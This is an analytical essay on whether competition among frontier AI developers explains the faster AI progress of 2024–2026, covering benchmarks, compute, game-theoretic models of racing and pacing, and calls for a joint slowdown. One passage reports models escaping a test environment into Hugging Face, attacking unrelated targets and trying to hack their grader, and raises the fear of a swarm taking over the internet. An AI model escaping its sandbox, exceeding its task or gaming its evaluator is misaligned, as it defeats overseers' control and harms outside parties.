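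*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bears on the third prediction. Redwood had 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 answer questions without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take a person about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizon for models that can reason and use tools has doubled about four times a year since 2024. The tasks differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a general improvement in the underlying models should have shown up in both.

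Reasoning models don't explain all of the acceleration, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. In the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the best score rose by 0.3 points. Over the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year is an average across both years.

METR's time-horizon measure shows the same thing more clearly. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had one of about 30 minutes, a doubling every 107 days. Sonnet's horizon was also longer than o1-preview's 22 minutes, although their intervals overlap widely.

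The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more compute for each answer, and having models write out their reasoning. Some non-reasoning models may have benefited from the increased reinforcement learning.

### More compute

Developers have used more compute every year, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress. Compute can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up, and in that case the models with the largest increases in compute should have improved most.

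Growth in training compute doesn't match the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with no obvious break in 2024. Several leading models used much less compute than that trend implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about three times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, although GPT-5 scored 24 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a quarter more compute than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 12 points higher. These are rough estimates (GPT-5's could be off by a factor of three either way), but they would have to be badly wrong for larger training runs to explain most of the gains.

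GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest attempt to improve a non-reasoning model with more compute, and it scored a substantial 8 points higher than the last GPT-4o. But o1, a reasoning model, had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 ten weeks earlier.

Growth in compute used outside the final training run fits the timing of the acceleration better than growth in compute used for the run itself. Chip sales grew fastest in 2023, and many of those chips would have gone into service in 2024, giving researchers more compute for experiments. Reasoning models also need compute to generate practice answers and to work through users' questions. The additional chips may therefore have been necessary for reasoning models rather than a separate cause of the acceleration.

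Compute could become a more important cause of acceleration from 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this speedup comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year and now makes up a larger share of the total. Higher revenue pays for more chips, but the increase came too late to affect AI progress in 2024.

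### AI doing part of the research

If AI systems speed up AI research, progress should accelerate once they are good enough to help, and most of all at the developers with the best internal models. This effect can't have caused a change in 2024, because a METR trial found that even the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions more recent data on how much AI now speeds them up.

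The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which grades research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades.

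By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) reports that Claude led 12% in May and 22% in July, and that by mid-August OpenAI's AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as its human researchers.

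These percentages measure shares of work, not speed. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To make research 1.9 times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other 74% by a factor of 1.4. That is plausible if Claude collaborates on most of that work, but experiments that need chips and time can also delay research.

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which compared scores on the company's own version of the index before and after October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded more broadly that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. This acceleration came on top of the one in 2024.

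METR's judgment about the cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its August risk report, which said AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Staff surveys are a poor way to settle the question. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in a survey that Anthropic had used.

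Epoch AI's scores show a similar change at Anthropic. The company's best public model improved by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic was 3 points behind OpenAI at the start of the second period and slightly ahead at the end, so a fifth of its gain in that period was catching up. The public frontier has stayed close to its linear trend. If AI is now doubling the pace of research, either most of the effect on released models is still to come, or Anthropic has gained more than the other developers.

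*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two ways progress can speed up. AI can add to the amount of research, or each unit of research can produce more, as happened when reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. Anyone who doubts that AI's work explains the recent speed-up has to attribute more of it to higher research productivity.

### Easier tests

Measured progress can also accelerate because of how the tests work. If that is the cause, scores should rise faster on the benchmarks developers watch most closely, and progress elsewhere should continue at its old rate.

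The WeirdML result and the slower progress on judgment both fit this, but they also fit the view that reinforcement learning produces real gains only in certain kinds of work. People who mostly use AI to write software have seen a real acceleration, even if those who use it for philosophy haven't.

Fithian found that the range from 2 to 30 minutes on METR's time horizon was unusually easy for models to cross. Models crossed most of it in 2024, from Claude 3 Opus at 6 minutes to the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30, which could explain some of the rapid growth that year.

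After that, however, growth stayed above its earlier pace when it should have fallen back to it. The horizon doubled about every 120 days from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 30 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very imprecise, but using OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the endpoint instead gives a doubling every 160 days, which is still faster than the long-run rate.

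### Competition as a cause in its own right

If competition explains the acceleration, progress should speed up as rivals get closer, whatever method they use. A developer should also improve faster when a rival threatens its position, and the most contested kinds of work should improve most.

The first prediction fits the data poorly after September 2024. The average gap between major releases from OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, according to a chart that spread on X in September 2026. 新智元's own count for 2026 gives 19 days. The leading models were also closer together by mid-2026. If closer rivalry had continued to raise the pace of research, the line for reasoning models should have curved upwards, but it stayed straight. Competition may have had its full effect by late 2024, or it may have offset a slowdown as the easy gains ran out, but neither would be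 visible in the scores.

Competition could still have contributed indirectly, through the other causes. It may have led developers to buy chips sooner, and it gives them a reason to automate their research before their rivals do. Any effect on the development of reasoning models would matter most, because these models explain more of the 2024 acceleration than any other cause.

OpenAI probably began the research behind o1 while GPT-4 still led, so competition may have influenced the model's release date more than the research itself. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model in December. Without rivals, it might have waited until the full model was ready, which would have delayed the public's first reasoning model by three months without slowing the research. But companies also release previews to learn from users.

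The trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year. If these models had arrived later and improved at the same rate, each month of delay would have lowered the public frontier by 1.2 points at any later date. In June 2026 the frontier was 18 points above the level projected from the trend for non-reasoning models. If competition brought reasoning models forward by six months, a figure used here only for illustration, it accounts for 7 of those points. Competition would then have made the acceleration start earlier without changing the rate of progress afterwards.

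### One industry, one history

Rivalry among frontier AI developers has increased since 2024, but so have their chips, revenue, use of reinforcement learning and use of AI in research. Because these possible causes rose together, statistics can't show how much each contributed to the acceleration, however precise the scores are. Economists who study competition can compare many industries over many years, but frontier AI is one industry with a few companies that sell to the same customers worldwide.

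It is hard to separate the effect of a new rival from that of reasoning models using the months between Claude 3 and o1-preview, because the measured rate of progress depends on where the period ends. Only GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set new records in that time. The frontier rose at a rate of 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but at 6.5 points a year if the period runs to the day before o1-preview. The lower rate is about the same as the overall trend for non-reasoning models.

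The best comparison of the periods before and after a rival caught up with OpenAI uses only non-reasoning models, up to GPT-4.5. Their best score rose by 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 and by 11 in the year after. OpenAI's rivals made five of the eight models that set new records for this group in the second year. This is evidence that competition sped up progress, but chips bought in 2023 were also coming into use, and later non-reasoning models may have learned from the output of reasoning models. GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead of its time, which would have made the next year look slow regardless of competition.

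Another approach is to compare how fast one developer improved when it was comfortably ahead and when it wasn't. Epoch AI's scores allow this for OpenAI:

| Period | OpenAI's position | Gain in its best score | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September to 17 December 2024 | Ahead by 1.5 to 7.5 points | 6.0 | 23 |
| 7 August to 18 November 2025 | Ahead by about 3 points | 0.3 | 1 |
| 18 November 2025 to 23 April 2026 | Overtaken by Google, ahead again after 23 days | 11.4 | 27 |
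| 9 June to 3 September 2026 | Behind Anthropic | about 4 | 18 |

The middle two rows are weaker evidence that competition sped up progress than they appear. OpenAI barely improved while it led and sped up when Google overtook it, but in late 2024 it improved almost as fast while well ahead. The rates also depend on where each period starts. The second period begins on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and starting it one day earlier would raise the rate from 1 to 10. OpenAI had also done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Google's model came out, so the gains in the third row can't all be a response to that model. Monthly data on internal scores and research budgets would allow a much better test of whether competition sped up progress.

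Finally, one could compare progress on work that many developers compete over with progress on work that few do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It didn't compare the areas by how much competition they had. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret. Programming is probably the most contested market for AI, but it is also one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, so fast progress there would fit either explanation.

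Comparing research judgment with programming helps separate the effect of competition from the effect of how easily a skill can be trained. The leading developers badly want models that can choose good research directions, because such models would help them automate AI research before their rivals do. Yet models have improved less at this than at programming. Competition gives developers a strong reason to improve both skills, so the gap probably exists because it is harder to train a model when nobody can quickly tell whether its answer was good.

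## Whether developers can hold back, alone or together

If rivalry sets the pace, a developer that slows down alone should lose ground, and a joint slowdown should be hard to maintain. Anthropic tried not to push the frontier in its first years, and in 2026 the heads of several developers called for a joint slowdown.

### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won a mass audience. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

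Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in one podcast interview that his company hadn't caused the acceleration around ChatGPT. In another, he said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other companies, but should do safety research on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

Neither statement rules out releasing the best model in the world, but some people left private conversations thinking that Anthropic had ruled it out. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood Amodei to have committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern, who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022, remembered that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but sell only second-best ones until someone else had raised the public standard.

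Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, so they fitted that description. Then Anthropic announced that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks and that frequent updates would follow. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, critics accused the company of misleading people. They argued that either the announcement was wrong and Claude 3 wasn't better than its rivals, or Anthropic was now pushing the frontier. They thought the company had benefited from its reputation for restraint, especially in hiring, and had never corrected that impression. They also quoted a leaked pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead "for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

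Anthropic's defenders answered that the company had never publicly promised to stay behind. Even someone summarizing the critics' case in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call* conceded that "nobody has quotes" from the private conversations with senior staff. One employee had never had the impression that Anthropic would stay behind, and thought its 2023 safety policy had made clear that the real limit was to go no faster than its safety measures allowed. Others pointed out that GPT-4 Turbo still beat Claude 3 on some tests, though one of them partly retracted this after using Claude 3 for a day. Gwern saw no contradiction between the investor pitch and the restraint, because a company can hold its best model back from sale and still be too far ahead for newcomers to catch up.

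Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place in June 2024 and held it for 84 days. By then Anthropic was plainly no longer holding back in the way Moskovitz and Gwern had described, so it mattered less whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier.

Competition could plausibly explain the change. One participant in the dispute dated it to the months after ChatGPT's launch, when the race intensified. Another doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. But if the stance was never firm, it could have changed without competitive pressure.

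Anthropic's decision not to stay second had little direct effect on the public frontier. If it had always stayed second, the best public model would have been weaker on 124 of the 838 days between Claude 3's release and mid-June 2026. For the first 40 of those days, the difference would have been 0.3 ECI points. Under Gwern's version of the policy, Anthropic's internal models would have improved just as fast. Any larger effect must have come from the pressure that Anthropic's launches put on OpenAI and Google, and release dates alone aren't enough to measure that pressure.

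Anthropic probably lost ground by holding Claude back in 2022. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. By 2026, Anthropic had recovered and was competing with OpenAI for first place, but it caught up only after it had begun releasing its best models.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

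Gan's model of three developers racing to superhuman AI gives a sense of how little one of them can do alone. In the model, each developer normally puts 50% of its compute into capability research. Gan then fixes one developer's research share at a lower level and works out how the other two respond. The months in this table follow from Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period:

| Restrained developer's research share | The other two developers' share | First to finish | Chance of catastrophe | First to finish if all three use the restrained share | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
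|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, one developer almost abandons capability research and finishes more than four years late, but the frontier reaches the same point only two months late. Its restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. About four fifths of the fall in hazard comes from the restrained developer's own work becoming safer, and the rest comes from the others slowing down. If the danger came only from whichever developer was in front, restraint by one developer would achieve even less.

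The other two developers slow down because they have one fewer serious competitor for the prize, which makes a head start worth less to them. But when one of three equal developers makes a small cut, Gan finds that the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer's business is worth without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With four developers, the threshold is eight times. Gan assumes the prize is worth exactly three times as much in the three-developer case, so a small cut leaves the others' research unchanged.

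### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon reach *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause if several well-funded frontier developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics read the warning as a business strategy to get regulators involved in frontier AI while Anthropic kept racing to develop it. The company said it would spend the following months asking governments and rivals whether a joint slowdown could work.

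The next month, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down automated AI research. It had 1,386 signatures by September, including those of Amodei, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement says that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The policy researchers Fist and Khan note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts both supported it.

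Some insiders thought their employers were still going too fast. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because it seemed more cautious. In early September, Coxon left the industry and said, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for *pacing*, or slowing the advance of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Working as a swarm of agents, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole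 internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
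- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman and Musk agreed within a day, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Altman promised similar access for outside evaluators. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also supported the idea. President Donald Trump did not, saying that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

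Other critics worried that a government-backed slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies. They included the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies.

xAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after the essay, and Anthropic launched two new Claude models in September. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both replaced their best models again. Support for pacing hadn't visibly slowed progress in publicly released models, though launch dates can't show whether research inside the companies slowed. The launches are consistent with Amodei's plan, which allows training to continue, and the companies had probably trained the September models before he published it.

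### When two rivals would both slow down

In Gan's model, each developer picks a research share once and can't react to the others. Real developers watch each other, which could make a joint slowdown easier to maintain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written partly in response to Amodei's proposal, models when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without government help.

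At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer is above it, a disaster that would end both businesses can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with how far above it the developer is.

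If developer *i* has capability $A_i$ and its rival has $A_j$, then *i* earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

Here α is how much a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β, which is smaller, is how much its rival's progress lowers them.

Pacing means that both developers move along the threshold at speed *g*. If both race instead, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, and the profits of each grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A developer that slows to *g* while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress goes on hurting it either way. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with λ, the danger of racing expressed as a constant rate of disaster:

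| Danger of racing | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They race. Both prefer racing together to pacing together. |
| λ between the two amounts | They may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | They can pace. Racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. |

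One of their examples shows how much expectations matter in the middle range. It has α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. One developer is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. With the danger and the size of the lead held fixed, slowing down is worth about 7% more to it than racing if it expects its rival to catch up and then match its pace, but 1.5% less if it expects its rival to keep racing regardless.

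In this range, public statements like Altman's and Musk's could help, because each developer has to be convinced that the others will slow down too. At lower levels of danger, such statements would be useless. Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two amounts fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a developer that keeps to the threshold is hardly slower than one that races. But when the danger grows steadily with distance from the threshold, developers may still race even if safety research is almost as fast as racing.

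The middle range has a width of (1 − *g*)β and exists only because each developer's progress hurts the other. In that range, two developers that race go faster than a cartel of the same two companies would choose to. But if the danger above the threshold is constant, a lone developer whose profits grew at the same rate α would also race whenever λ was below (1 − *g*)α. Its α would probably be smaller, since it would have no rivals to win customers from, so it would slow down at a lower level of danger. How much of the speed is due to competition depends on how much smaller α would be.

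Fudenberg and Koh model two developers who know exactly where the safety threshold is. In practice, there are more than two developers, and they disagree about how dangerous their AI models are. One that thinks the danger is low will race even if its rivals would pace. However, Fudenberg and Koh also assume that developers care only about their own profits, and they point out that pacing would be easier if developers gave any weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

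### Models that rivals can't see

A joint slowdown also depends on detecting violations. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that developers see each other's work only when it is released, after a lag *L*. A developer that secretly starts racing therefore gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

When the danger is high enough, the developers pace however long the lag is. In the middle range, they can pace only if the lag is short. With the numbers from the example above and a constant danger, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits. The unit of time is how long a racing developer takes to double its profits if its rival stands still:

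| Danger of racing, λ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag at which both can pace | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | no limit |

These are illustrations and don't convert into months for real companies. The extension also assumes that a model is harmless until its release, but in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did their damage during testing. If unreleased models are dangerous, cheating in secret is riskier for the cheater and less tempting than the table implies.

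The lag creates a problem for developers that keep their strongest models from the public but can still use them for research, as Anthropic could with Mythos. If such a developer also keeps a model's abilities secret, its rivals have more reason to suspect they are falling behind.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the reverse in June, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The developer with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it for that. Howard reasoned that the frontier then couldn't advance "by definition", and criticised Anthropic for using its own top model in this way. His conclusion is too strong, because the leader could still make progress with its staff and weaker models, and a follower using the best model could overtake it. But the rule would reduce the reward for being ahead, which drives the race in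 Gan's model. Howard didn't want to slow AI down and offered the rule as a challenge to people who said they did.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could shorten the lag more directly. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an organisation that could do this, by tracking what developers have built before they release it. For this to support a joint slowdown, rivals would need to learn what the evaluators find, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment that autumn to avoid helping its rivals. An evaluator could avoid revealing a developer's methods by reporting only whether the developer had stayed within an agreed limit, but the developers would first have to agree on that limit.

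### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

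The outside audits resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord has no limits on progress like those in his second step. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, and its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

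Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed. The audits might lead developers to do more safety research, and in Gan's model that would make them race harder. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the danger at any given speed would fall, and developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 16. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4%.

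The model probably exaggerates this response. Its developers earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no revenue by taking computing power away from them. In the example, research and safety use all the computing power. Real developers need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. The model is more convincing on the general point that when safety measures make speed less dangerous, they also weaken a developer's reason to go slowly.

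Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to limit speed wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are less pessimistic. In their model, both developers can keep to a slow pace if each knows that the other would resume racing after any breach, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. This works only if the danger is at least moderate and the lag is short enough.

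Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow research would go much further than such meetings.

### The lead over China

Even if American developers kept to a joint limit, others could continue at full speed. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average 8 ECI points behind the frontier in early 2026, about half a year of progress. Suppose that AI becomes critically dangerous 15 points above today's frontier, a level the leading American developers would reach in a year at the current pace. If they halved their pace, they would reach it in two years. Chinese developers that kept improving by 15 points a year would overtake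 them after about 13 months and reach the dangerous level after 18. The slowdown would then delay that level by six months instead of twelve.

This calculation is pessimistic because followers learn a great deal from the leaders' models. If the leaders slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Limits on chip exports to China could have a similar effect. Amodei wants to keep those limits while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China, and he believes developers can pace frontier development without giving up America's lead. The smaller that lead is, the more such pacing depends on an agreement with China.

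In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Unlike the accord, the law would also limit the speed of development, both to pace progress at the frontier and to keep AI self-improvement from becoming fully recursive. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and that he still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

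### How far to believe the stated reasons

Developers have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals for the pace of AI progress. A company that says it would slow down if the others did can appear responsible while keeping its revenue, and it gives up nothing until a joint slowdown begins. A company near the front might also gain from rules that preserve the current ranking. Amodei himself argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

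It is unclear whether the other chief executives meant their support. Musk's xAI was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had little to gain from a freeze that kept every company in its place, but slower progress at the leading companies could have given it time to catch up. The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence of sincere support, because its signatories see how their companies make decisions and many would presumably earn less if those companies grew more slowly. Still, they asked the government to develop tools for slowing down and didn't ask their own employers to slow down first.

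Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative. Anthropic kept the first Claude unreleased, restricted access to Mythos, and gave outside evaluators access. So competition doesn't make restraint impossible for a company near the front. But these steps don't by themselves reduce the computing power that goes into the next model, and reducing it would slow progress in the most capable internal models.

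In his November essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's strategy adds to the pressure. To encourage a "race to the top", he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Those companies then became much more interested in the practices. He writes that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The admission is more credible than a complaint about rivals because it runs against his company's interest, but he doesn't say how large the effect is.

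In his first essay, Amodei also writes that a slowdown "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he believed that then, Anthropic wouldn't have paused in 2023 even without rivals, so competition doesn't explain why it kept going. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he thought the danger was still in the range where developers race because they prefer to.
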